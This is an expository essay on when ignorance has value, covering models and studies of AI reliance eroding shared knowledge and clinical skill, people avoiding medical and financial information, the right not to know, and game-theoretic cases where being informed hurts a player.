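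General knowledge here means 1 divided by the current uncertainty. When general knowledge shrinks, studying individual patients becomes less useful, so doctors put in even less effort.

Whether this continues until no general knowledge is left depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. Suppose very little general knowledge is left, and it falls to a quarter of that level. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to 1/16, and the reward for effort falls by half. If the elasticity is 3, effort falls to 1/8, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to 1/32, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

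An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by 10%.

Above an elasticity of 4, a community can settle at a high level of general knowledge or at none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI advice raises the starting amount needed to reach the high level, and beyond a certain accuracy every community ends up with none. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point at which it suddenly collapses. Under a mild further assumption, welfare in both cases eventually falls as the AI becomes more accurate, though it may rise at first.

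One remedy is for people to share what they learn more widely, which always raises welfare in the model. Another is for a regulator to add random errors to the AI's advice, or "garble" it in Blackwell's sense. This could never help a lone decision-maker, but it can help a community by giving its members a reason to keep learning. The best such policy permanently limits the advice's accuracy, but if general knowledge has fallen too far, it first withholds the advice until that knowledge recovers.

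The limit would be hard to set because, in a very large community where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by 25% would cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI can weaken the incentive to add to shared knowledge, but make five objections to Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The most important is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. They expect it to vary widely, because licensing, legal liability and professional pride encourage doctors and engineers to keep learning, while other people may lack these incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues largely agree, saying that training requirements can make effort less elastic.

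However, they define elasticity differently. In the original model, it is how strongly effort responds to its reward, while Kallel and El Louadi define it as how strongly effort responds to the AI's accuracy. They propose to study this by comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times. An estimate from such a study could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4.

They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. In another version, better AI also helps people pool what they know, but general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy grows without limit,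 unless the pooling improves fast enough. The objection succeeds only if AI's contribution to general knowledge grows fast enough to make up for the lost human effort.

One further objection is that the model treats the kinds of knowledge as fixed, so it leaves out new skills that people develop by working with AI. Another is that similar fears have a long history, beginning with Socrates's warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. Kallel and El Louadi admit that AI may be different, because it can replace reasoning and not only the storage of results. The earlier false alarms are therefore weak evidence that fears about AI are mistaken.

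Their last objection is that limiting accuracy is politically unrealistic, since no company wants to make its product worse. They prefer the other remedy, which is to support universities, professional bodies and open repositories that check and share human knowledge. But how that knowledge is shared also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialized local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

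Another criticism, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap. Experienced people who stay on and teach beginners might preserve general knowledge for longer, but they would also have to update it.

The best evidence that people are contributing less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model would predict this decline, but Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. The study measured public discussion on one site, so it did not show that programmers as a group knew less.

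### Measured effects on individual skill

People who stop practising may also lose the ability to work without help. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using an AI system that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

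*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. It also warns that the Polish study did not assign examinations at random, so differences between patients or seasonal changes could explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of a similar system. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

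| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change of between a 24% fall and a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth after they stopped using the AI. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

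The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would fit both results. Or there may have been no loss in Poland to begin with.

Lost skill matters when the AI is missing or wrong. Suppose a doctor's detection rate rises by 3 percentage points when she uses an AI system, but falls by 6 when she works without it, because she has lost skill. She will find more growths overall than she did before if she uses the system in more than two-thirds of her examinations. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so for doctors like them, no measurable benefit would offset any skill they lost.

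Randomized experiments give clearer evidence about cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some could get answers from an assistant based on GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

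That comparison was unfair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. People who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement with the AI's help but not without it. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, instead used a test taken before anyone had help. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% for people who had used the AI against 77% for those who hadn't, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. The better experiment is therefore evidence of a small loss of performance, but only weak evidence that people give up sooner.

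In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. This suggests that hints do less harm, but people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had one. An assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their scores, so the groups probably differed in ability or motivation to begin with.

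The people without an assistant had also just practised on 11 problems by themselves, so some of the gap may come from practice the others missed rather than skill they lost. Someone who will always have the assistant may not need that practice, but a student who must pass an exam without it does.

### Could people go back?

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask when a population that relies on AI would return to working without it. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1, which rises towards 1 when she works unaided and decays towards 0 when she relies on AI. She earns an amount equal to her skill when she works unaided, and a fixed amount b when she works with AI. People occasionally compare themselves with a random peer, and tend to adopt the peer's way of working if the peer earns more.

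A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, they give up AI only if b falls below a much lower threshold, 0.32 in the main example. A person who gives up AI earns almost nothing at first, so few people imitate her, and she may go back to AI before she has recovered her skill. A temporary drop in prices could therefore push b above 1 and leave people dependent on AI long after prices rise again.

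The threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, but not on how quickly they forget. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, which makes returning easier. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can also end up in opposite states if the remaining skill is divided differently between users and non-users.

These predictions rest on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and nobody has observed such a trap in a real profession. The trap also depends on people judging by current earnings. If b is 0.6, a person who looked ahead could stop using AI, accept low earnings for a while, and eventually earn close to 1. An employer who paid staff while they retrained could also get them out of the trap. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, looking further ahead would not be enough, because most of the benefit of each person's effort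 would still go to others.

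## Can ignorance be wanted for its own sake?

Someone who leaves medicine to her doctor would usually accept the doctor's knowledge if it came without effort. Other people turn down useful knowledge that they could have without effort. A student who has just taken the first of two exams may not want to hear the answers, because learning of a mistake might distract her in the second. She wants ignorance as a means to better action, as does the teacher who covers the names on essays for fear of reasoning badly. A man who skips a scan so that he can go on hoping wants ignorance as a means to a feeling.

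Someone may leave a friend's diary closed because she wants to respect her friend's privacy, not because she wants a feeling or a better decision. Not reading the diary is part of respecting that privacy.

We can tell these motives apart by imagining a harmless pill that keeps people calm and focused whatever they learn. With the pill, the student could hear the answers and the man could have his scan. The friend would still leave the diary closed, because reading it would be disrespectful. But even her ignorance may have no value by itself, only as part of her respect for the diary's owner.

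### The spoiled crime novel

Some invented numbers show how a spoiler can leave a reader worse off in Schwarz's crime-novel case. Suppose she values the novel at 10 if she doesn't know the villain and at 4 if she does, and values a biography at 6. If she chooses now, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she looks at a plot summary first, she reads the biography and gets 6. That is the right choice once she knows the plot, and she has no reason to regret it, but the summary has left her 4 worse off. If the novel were the only book in the house, she would read it either way, and the summary would leave her 6 worse off without changing what she did.

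Good's proof leaves out this loss. The novel is gripping whoever the villain is, but knowing that it's the butler spoils it for her. The proof uses the novel's value if the butler did it, which is 10, but it should use the novel's value if the butler did it and she knows, which is 4.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating reading in suspense and reading with the answer known as different acts. The theorem then still holds, because it only compares choices from the same set of acts, and looking at the summary removes reading in suspense from the set. The reader still shouldn't look at the summary, but the theorem no longer applies to that decision.

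A mystery reader may want ignorance only as a means to the thrill of suspense, and then a pill that produced the thrill would do as well. If she wants to work out who the villain is from the clues, no such pill could replace her ignorance, because she can't solve a puzzle whose answer she already knows. In both cases she wants ignorance only until the last chapter, and she would probably be annoyed if the novel never named the villain.

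### Putting feelings into the calculation

Economists have several ways to model a person who cares about when she learns something. Suppose a coin toss today decides whether a woman will receive a prize worth 10 next year. She can hear the result now or next year, and she can't act on it in the meantime. Under standard expected utility theory, her chance of winning the prize is worth 5 in both cases, so she should be indifferent.

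Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, set out a theory for agents who are not indifferent, and whose choices no single utility function over payoffs can represent. In a simple version, a function f converts what the agent expects from the future into its value to her today:

Value today = sum over what she might learn today of [probability of learning it] × f(expected payoff, given what she learns)

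If f(x) = √x, hearing now is worth 0.5 × √10 = 1.58 and hearing later is worth √5 = 2.24, so she prefers to wait. If f(x) = x², hearing now is worth 50 and hearing later is worth 25, so she prefers to hear now. She is indifferent if f is a straight line.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy offered a psychological reason for such preferences in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). Beliefs about the future cause hope, anxiety and suspense in the present, and Caplin and Leahy count these feelings as part of an agent's utility. A medical test may therefore improve a patient's treatment but make the years before the illness worse.

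Suppose a woman may carry a gene for an illness that would begin in twenty years. Dread reduces her well-being over those years by 40 × p² units, where p is her credence that she carries the gene. An early treatment would benefit a carrier by 12 units but harm a non-carrier by 40. She can take a free and perfectly accurate test.

If her risk is 50%, she won't take the treatment without a test, and she suffers 10 units of dread. If she takes the test, half the time she will learn that she is a carrier and suffer 40 units of dread, which averages 20. The treatment adds an average of 0.5 × 12 = 6 units of health. The test therefore adds 10 units of dread but only 6 of health on average, so she should refuse it.

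| Risk before the test | Dread without the test | Average dread with the test | Medical gain | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 6 | −4 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 30 | 9 | 1.5 |

A more useful treatment could change her mind. At a risk of 50%, a treatment worth 24 to a carrier would make the test worth 12 − 10 = 2 to her.

Fear of bad news doesn't by itself justify refusing the test. If her dread were 40 × p, it would be 20 without the test and 20 on average with it, because the possible relief and despair would balance exactly. She refuses because a bad result would add 30 units of dread while a good one would remove only 10. Someone who finds uncertainty hardest to bear might want the test even without a treatment.

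Caplin and Leahy's agents believe what their evidence supports. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, instead suppose that people hold whatever beliefs give them the highest average well-being, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the losses from decisions based on those beliefs. People need not choose these beliefs consciously.

A little optimism then nearly always helps. Suppose each percentage point of optimism about her health gives a woman 0.1 units of comfort, while b points of optimism lose her 0.005 × b² units through worse planning. One point gains her 0.1 units and loses her only 0.005. The best amount is 10 points, which gains her 1 unit and loses her 0.5. At 20 points, the gain and the loss are equal. Small errors do little harm because plans close to the best one are nearly as good, as the Chevrolet buyer found when she guessed her threshold. A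 conclusive test can hurt someone like this woman because it leaves no room for comforting beliefs.

### Refusing medical tests

Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disease that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test gives a definite answer. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied about 1,000 people at risk in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). Before joining, all had chosen not to take the test, so they were not typical of everyone at risk. Fewer than 10% took it before a diagnosis, although testing became more common as their risk increased (see the table above).

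Untested people were too optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, much as if they didn't have the gene. Oster and colleagues therefore thought Brunnermeier and Parker's theory explained their findings better than standard theory.

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, reply that some of this optimism may be a symptom. The disease damages parts of the brain involved in noticing one's own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately. In one study Klinowski and Paulsen cite, participants already knew they carried the gene, yet half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first.

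Their best evidence comes from Oster and colleagues' own data. Some participants put their risk at 0% when an examiner's observations implied at least 99%, and this was most common among those with the most visible symptoms. If people were choosing comforting beliefs, the share who saw no risk should not rise as the evidence against those beliefs grew, but damage to self-awareness would explain the rise.

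This objection can't explain all the refusals, since many people at risk don't carry the gene and have no such damage. They may well be protecting their hopes or avoiding dread. But the data from people with symptoms probably exaggerate how far a healthy person will go to keep a comforting belief.

People also avoid information about diseases that don't affect self-awareness. In *Prevalence and Determinants of Medical Information Avoidance* (2025), Konstantin Offer and colleagues combined 92 studies covering more than half a million participants and estimated that nearly a third of people avoid medical information. The rate was about 40% for Alzheimer's and Huntington's, 29% for cancer and 24% for diabetes. This fits the idea that people are more willing to face bad news they can do something about, although the diseases differ in other ways too.

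People's stated interest in a test can be a poor predictor of whether they take it. Before a test for Huntington's was available, most people at risk told researchers they would take it, but far fewer did once it was. But Scientific American describes a study in which a survey of people's tendency to avoid information did predict, to some extent, whether they avoided potentially painful websites two weeks later, including one about their risk of burnout.

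### Investors who look away

Investors can feel bad about a loss before it changes how much they spend or save. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009) that Scandinavian investors checked their portfolios less often when markets were flat or falling. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues found in *Financial Attention* (2016) that American investors logged in to their retirement accounts 9.5% less after the market fell.

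These investors could still hear about a fall on the news, and avoided only seeing exactly what it had done to their own savings. Some of the gap may also come from people who log in after a rise to enjoy their gains. Investors would then be seeking pleasure as well as avoiding pain, but feelings would still explain when they look. An investor who looks away because she expects to panic and sell has a different motive, since she is acting on doubts about her own judgment.

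People seem to start avoiding information in childhood. In *Becoming an Ostrich* (2025), Radhika Santhanagopalan, Jane Risen and Katherine Kinzler studied children aged 5 to 10. The youngest mostly wanted information even when it might upset them, while older children were more likely to avoid such information. So people may learn to avoid information as they come to foresee how it will make them feel.

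### Would you want to know when you will die?

In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked whether people would want to know about ten events, some good and some bad. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender, region and size of town. The table gives some of the German results.

| Question | Would not want to know |
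| --- | --- |
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| How a football match you are watching on video ended | 76.9% |
| What you will get for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
| Whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

Only about 1% of people in each country wanted to know everything. The Spanish results were similar overall, although more Spaniards wanted their Christmas presents to be a surprise (69%) and fewer wanted to wait to learn the sex of a child (35%).

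The survey doesn't show that people refuse most knowledge of this kind, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked questions that seemed likely to produce refusals, and nobody could tell the participants when they would die. The sapphire question is also a poor example of deliberate ignorance. The test would have cost €50 and the buyer could not return the stone, so many people may have thought the test was a waste of money.

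Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute the refusals to regret. In their theory, a person imagines how much better or worse off she would be after each possible answer than if she had stayed ignorant. She then avoids the choice that could cause the greatest regret. Suppose learning that she will die young would leave her 50 units worse off, and learning that she will live long would leave her 20 units better off. She refuses to find out because knowing could cause a regret of 50, while staying ignorant could cause a regret of at most 20.

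This rule doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If the chance of an early death were 10% and the chance of a long life 90%, knowing would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 on average, so an expected-utility maximizer would want to know. Someone following the regret rule would still refuse. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero defend the rule for questions like divorce, where people can't easily estimate probabilities.

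As the theory predicts, people who avoided financial gambles were more likely to refuse to know, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points for gambles over gains and 3 for gambles over losses. Dread rather than regret could also explain this pattern, because the woman who feared a bad test result more than she hoped for a good one was also avoiding a kind of gamble.

People who didn't want to know when they would die usually didn't want to know the cause either. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the answers always matched. Answers to the pleasant or neutral questions correlated only weakly with one another (0.14 on average) and with answers about death and divorce (0.16). This is weak evidence against a general taste for ignorance, and it suggests that people avoid bad news and protect surprises for different reasons.

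### Sorting the motives

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information, and classify the motives for it by six things it can do for people. The examples and the last column below connect their list to the three ways of wanting ignorance.

| Hertwig and Engel's motive | Example | Why the agent wants ignorance |
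| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulating emotions and avoiding regret | A person at risk who refuses a genetic test | As a means to a feeling |
| Keeping suspense and surprise | A reader who avoids spoilers | As part of an experience, or as a means to a feeling |
| Improving performance | A student between two exams | As a means to better action |
| Gaining a strategic advantage | A negotiator who can't reveal what she doesn't know | To change what others do |
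| Being impartial | A teacher who covers the names on essays | As a means to better action |
| Managing limited attention | A commuter who skips most of the news | As a means to better action |

Hertwig and Engel's list of motives for ignorance includes strategic ones, such as avoiding blame or an obligation. Leaving a friend's diary closed doesn't fit easily anywhere on the list. The list also has no place for ignorance that people want for its own sake, because Hertwig and Engel describe each kind of ignorance as a way to get something else.

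One refusal can also have several motives. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's *Uncertainty about paternity* is about whether a man wants to know if he is his child's biological father. A DNA test could settle the question, but the answer can lead to divorce or disinheritance. A man who refuses the test may dread the result or think that testing would betray his trust in the child's mother.

Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock found a similar mixture of motives among Germans who chose not to read the files the East German secret police had kept on them. Some thought the files no longer mattered, and some didn't want to learn that a friend or relative had informed on them. Someone who didn't want to learn this could be protecting herself from pain, protecting the relationship, or both.

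### Is there a right not to know?

Under the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, doctors should respect a patient's wish not to be told about her own health. Doctors apply a similar idea to children. According to Quest Diagnostics, a company that sells medical tests, doctors generally don't test healthy children for Huntington's disease, because there is no effective treatment and a test would take away the child's chance to decide later whether to know.

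The philosopher Roberto Andorno defended the right not to know in 2004 by appealing to autonomy, a person's control over her own life. He thought a person should have this right only if she had expressed a wish not to know, and that a risk of serious harm to other people could override it. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued in 2001 that autonomy can't support such a right, because people need information to control their lives. A woman who doesn't know that she carries the gene can't take it into account when deciding whether to have children.

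Harris and Keywood are right that refusing information can reduce a person's control over her later decisions. But deciding what to find out is also a way to control one's life, and people may give up options for something they care about more. Someone who takes a monastic vow has fewer choices afterwards, but she can still take the vow freely.

The right not to know is also hard to protect. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn his version of a gene linked to Alzheimer's. The researchers left that gene out of the published genome, but other geneticists pointed out that they could infer his version from the surrounding DNA. Relatives' tests can create the same problem. If a woman whose grandfather had Huntington's tests positive for it, her parent on that side must carry the mutation too, even if that parent never wanted to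 know. She therefore can't use her right to know without the risk that her parent will find out.

Even a well-established right not to know would not prove that ignorance is valuable. People have a right to refuse a treatment that would do them good, and a right not to know may also protect choices that are bad for them.

### Can a virtue require ignorance?

Julia Driver argued in *The Virtues of Ignorance* (1989) that some virtues depend on ignorance. Her main example is modesty. Someone who knows exactly how talented she is and plays it down seems to be showing false modesty. Driver concluded that a modest person must sincerely underrate herself, though not so much that she is self-abasing.

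Other philosophers think that a modest person can know how good she is. Owen Flanagan replied that she only has to avoid overrating herself, and G. F. Schueler argued that she doesn't care whether her achievements impress people. Nicolas Bommarito later suggested that she pays little attention to her achievements. On these accounts, a great chess player can be modest while knowing her own ranking, whereas on Driver's account she would have to be wrong about how well she plays.

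Driver thinks modesty is a virtue because of its good effects, such as preventing envy and resentment. So even if she is right about modesty, it doesn't follow that ignorance is good in itself. A person also can't easily choose this kind of ignorance, since to underrate herself deliberately she would have to know what she was underrating.

### What knowledge is worth by itself

Many philosophers, following Aristotle, think that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. On this view, someone who chooses ignorance gives up something good even if the knowledge would never have helped her. If the woman with a 50% risk valued knowing the truth about her own body at 5, the test would be worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her, and she should take it despite the dread.

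The argument adds a reason against ignorance, but other values can outweigh it. The value of knowledge also seems to depend on what it is about. Hardly anyone thinks her life would be better if she knew how many grains of sand are on a beach. A friend's secrets may be more interesting, but that may not be a good reason to read them. People who protect a surprise usually lose very little knowledge, because the reader still finds out later who the villain is, and the parents still find out the sex of their child.

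Ignorance has final value only if the agent wants it even when it does nothing for her feelings, actions or relationships. Perhaps the closest case is a person who finds a dead stranger's diary and leaves it closed, although nobody would ever know if she read it and she would feel no guilt. But if she found a note from the writer inviting anyone to read the diary, she would probably open it. She values the writer's control over his private thoughts, and her ignorance matters only because he would have wanted it.

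Another candidate is a person who thinks life is better with some mysteries and would refuse to learn whether there is an afterlife even if the answer could not disturb her. This preference is coherent, since Bostrom's list allows for final goals that involve ignorance, and expected utility theory lets us assign a value to not knowing, like anything else. It is harder to establish that anyone has this preference, because a person like this may want the mystery for the awe and wonder she feels, not for its own sake.

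Researchers could test whether people want ignorance for its own sake by asking those who refuse an answer whether they would still refuse it if a pill kept their feelings from changing. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero didn't include this question in their survey, so the 57% of Germans who would rather not know about life after death may have been protecting their hope or their faith, or they may have thought the question should stay unanswered.

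## When does not knowing give an advantage over others?

A reader who avoids spoilers gains from her ignorance even if nobody else knows about it. In other situations, an agent gains only because other people believe she is ignorant and treat her differently. Good's theorem doesn't apply in these situations, because it assumes that investigating something doesn't change the rest of the world. Ponssard (1976) points out in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* that an agent's competitors may change their plans when she investigates.

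### A loan and two horses

Wheeler illustrates this with a two-player game from Osborne's textbook. The payoffs below are Osborne's, with the one number he leaves open set to its highest value. The story is invented to fit them. A lender can lend money to a shopkeeper or keep it. The shopkeeper can buy stock or bet on one of two horses that are equally likely to win. Without the loan she has half as much to spend, so she gets half as much from any choice.

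| What the shopkeeper does | Lender gets if he lends | Shopkeeper gets if he lends | Lender gets if he doesn't | Shopkeeper gets if he doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys stock | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backs the winner | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Backs the loser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If neither the lender nor the borrower knows which horse will win, a bet is worth 1.5 to the borrower with the loan and 0.75 without it. Buying stock is better for her in both cases. The lender can work this out, so he lends, and each gets 2.

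Now suppose someone tells the shopkeeper the winner, and the lender knows she has been told. She will back the winner whether or not he lends, so he keeps his money. She gets 1.5 and he gets 1. With lower values of Osborne's open number, she would get less.

If she secretly learns the winner, the lender still expects her to buy stock, so he lends. She bets his money and gets 3. If he wrongly believes that she knows the winner, he refuses to lend, and she buys what stock she can and gets 1.

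| Shopkeeper's payoff | Lender thinks she doesn't know | Lender thinks she knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't know | 2 | 1 |
| She knows | 3 | 1.5 |

She does better if she knows the winner, whatever the lender believes. She loses only because he believes she knows, which leaves her worse off by 1 if she doesn't know and by 1.5 if she does.

Savage argued that a person can always ignore an observation, but the lender has no reason to expect her to ignore the tip, since she would gain by using it. Secrecy may not help either. If the lender knows that tips are free and that nobody would notice her listening to one, he should assume she has listened. To get the loan, she must either be ignorant and able to show it or bind herself in some way, such as by having the lender pay her wholesaler directly.

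A slight suspicion that she has had a tip does her no harm, because the lender still lends. If he thinks the probability of a tip is q, lending is worth 2(1 − q) to him, so he lends as long as q is below 1/2. In that range, her expected payoff before she finds out whether a tip is coming is 2 + q. It rises towards 2.5 as tips become more likely, then falls to 1.25 once q passes 1/2 and he stops lending. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) reports a similar pattern in games where one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. A little information helps her, but beyond a threshold her rival switches to a safer strategy, which leaves her worse off.

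### When more information cannot hurt

Game theorists usually compare situations by their equilibria, sets of choices in which no player could gain by changing only her own. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the standard examples compare equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows a player is ignorant and one in which everyone knows she is informed. He argues that both cases should be parts of one larger game, and proves that a player who alone receives better information is then never worse off in equilibrium.

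In the lending game, this means comparing the shopkeeper's payoffs while the lender's belief stays the same, and knowing the winner is then always better for her. But if she is offered a tip in public, she can't keep the lender's belief from changing, so the theorem gives her no reason to accept. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, take Neyman's point to be that a player may not want information because others would know she was receiving it.

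Even public information is safe if the players want the same thing. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan and colleagues (2003) consider games in which one outcome is best for every player, given the better information. They prove that this outcome is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. For example, two rescuers who care only about finding a lost child can safely share everything they know, provided they manage to coordinate.

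The condition is hard to relax. Whenever a range of possible payoffs includes no single outcome that is best for everyone, Bassan and colleagues can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers to have less information. Information can even make everyone worse off, as in their card game, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) describe in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

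When neither player has seen the card, the one who goes last names the other colour, and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. If only the first player had seen the card, and the second knew that he had, he would name the true colour and she would copy him, so he would still get $1 less than if neither had seen it.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information can't hurt the player who gets it. In two-player poker, each player's equilibrium result is the best average she can guarantee against any opponent. She can still use the same strategy after learning more, so her guarantee can't get worse. A player can therefore lose by being informed only if the players have something to gain from each other. The lender and the shopkeeper, for example, make 4 between them if he lends and only 2.5 if her knowledge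 deters him.

An outsider may be able to exploit this. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies which outcomes a "maven" can bring about by choosing what to tell the players. A maven has information that matters to the players but isn't playing. In the lending game, a maven could threaten to tell the shopkeeper the winner in public. Neither she nor the lender wants this, so she would pay up to 0.5 for his silence and the lender up to 1.

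### Threats that never arrive

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) analysed conflicts ranging from wage negotiations to taking the right of way from a taxi. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his own freedom, because his opponent then has to adjust to him. Ignorance is one way to give up freedom. A pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at her phone can't give way to a taxi she hasn't seen, so the driver has to brake.

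A threat has to reach its target to work. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), gives the examples of a child crying too loudly to hear a parent's threat and a witness in custody whom nobody can intimidate into lying because nobody can tell him what to say.

Suppose an extortionist writes to a shop owner demanding $4,000 and threatening to do $10,000 of damage if she doesn't pay. Doing the damage would cost him $500 in effort and risk. If she reads the letter and believes it, she pays. But if he knows that she never opens her post, he can't gain anything by writing to her.

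But her ignorance protects her only if he is nearly certain, before he makes the threat, that she won't read his letter. If r is the probability that she will read it, and he always carries out his threats, then writing is worth 4,000r − 500(1 − r) to him, which is positive whenever r is above 1/9. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will read the letter, he will write, and if she doesn't read it she will lose $10,000 instead of $4,000.

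The writer of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, escaped someone's threats by blocking their calls and emails, spending time away from home, and pretending not to have received any messages that got through. The pretence was possible because the other person couldn't check. It also helped that a person who makes threats in anger may not be bound to carry them out.

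Not seeing what a rival has done can also help when nobody makes a threat. Suppose two farmers sell berries at the same market, where the price of a crate in dollars is 12 minus the total number of crates. If neither sees what the other brings, each brings 4 crates, sells them for $4 each and earns $16. Suppose instead that the second farmer can see the first one's cart before loading her own, and he knows she can. He brings 6 crates, and her best response is to bring 3. The price falls to $3, so he earns $18 and she earns $9.

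She would earn $16 again if she could show him that she never looks. He could then no longer make her cut back, and if he brought 6 crates to her 4, the price would be $2 and he would earn only $12. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, treat this disadvantage of the second mover as a standard example of harmful information. They prove that in almost every game, unless the kinds of possible change are limited, some small change in what the players know would leave a player better informed but worse off. The result doesn't establish how often such changes occur in practice.

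### Trade, insurance and investment

Markets depend on people being willing to deal with each other, so there are many ways to lose by being informed. Wheeler cites the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad.

| | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good car | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Bad car | $2,000 | $3,000 |
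| Average | $5,000 | $6,500 |

If neither side can tell whether a car is good or bad, they can trade at $5,750, and each expects to gain $750. If the seller can tell and the buyer knows this, the buyer still can't offer more than $6,500 for a car of unknown quality, and no seller would sell a good car at that price. The buyer concludes that any car for sale is bad, so they trade only bad cars, at perhaps $2,500. The seller then gains $500 half the time, an average of $250, so the ability to judge cars has cost her an average of $500.

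If she could keep this ability secret, she would keep the good cars and sell the bad ones at the price of $5,750, gaining $1,875 on average, so the buyer's fear is reasonable.

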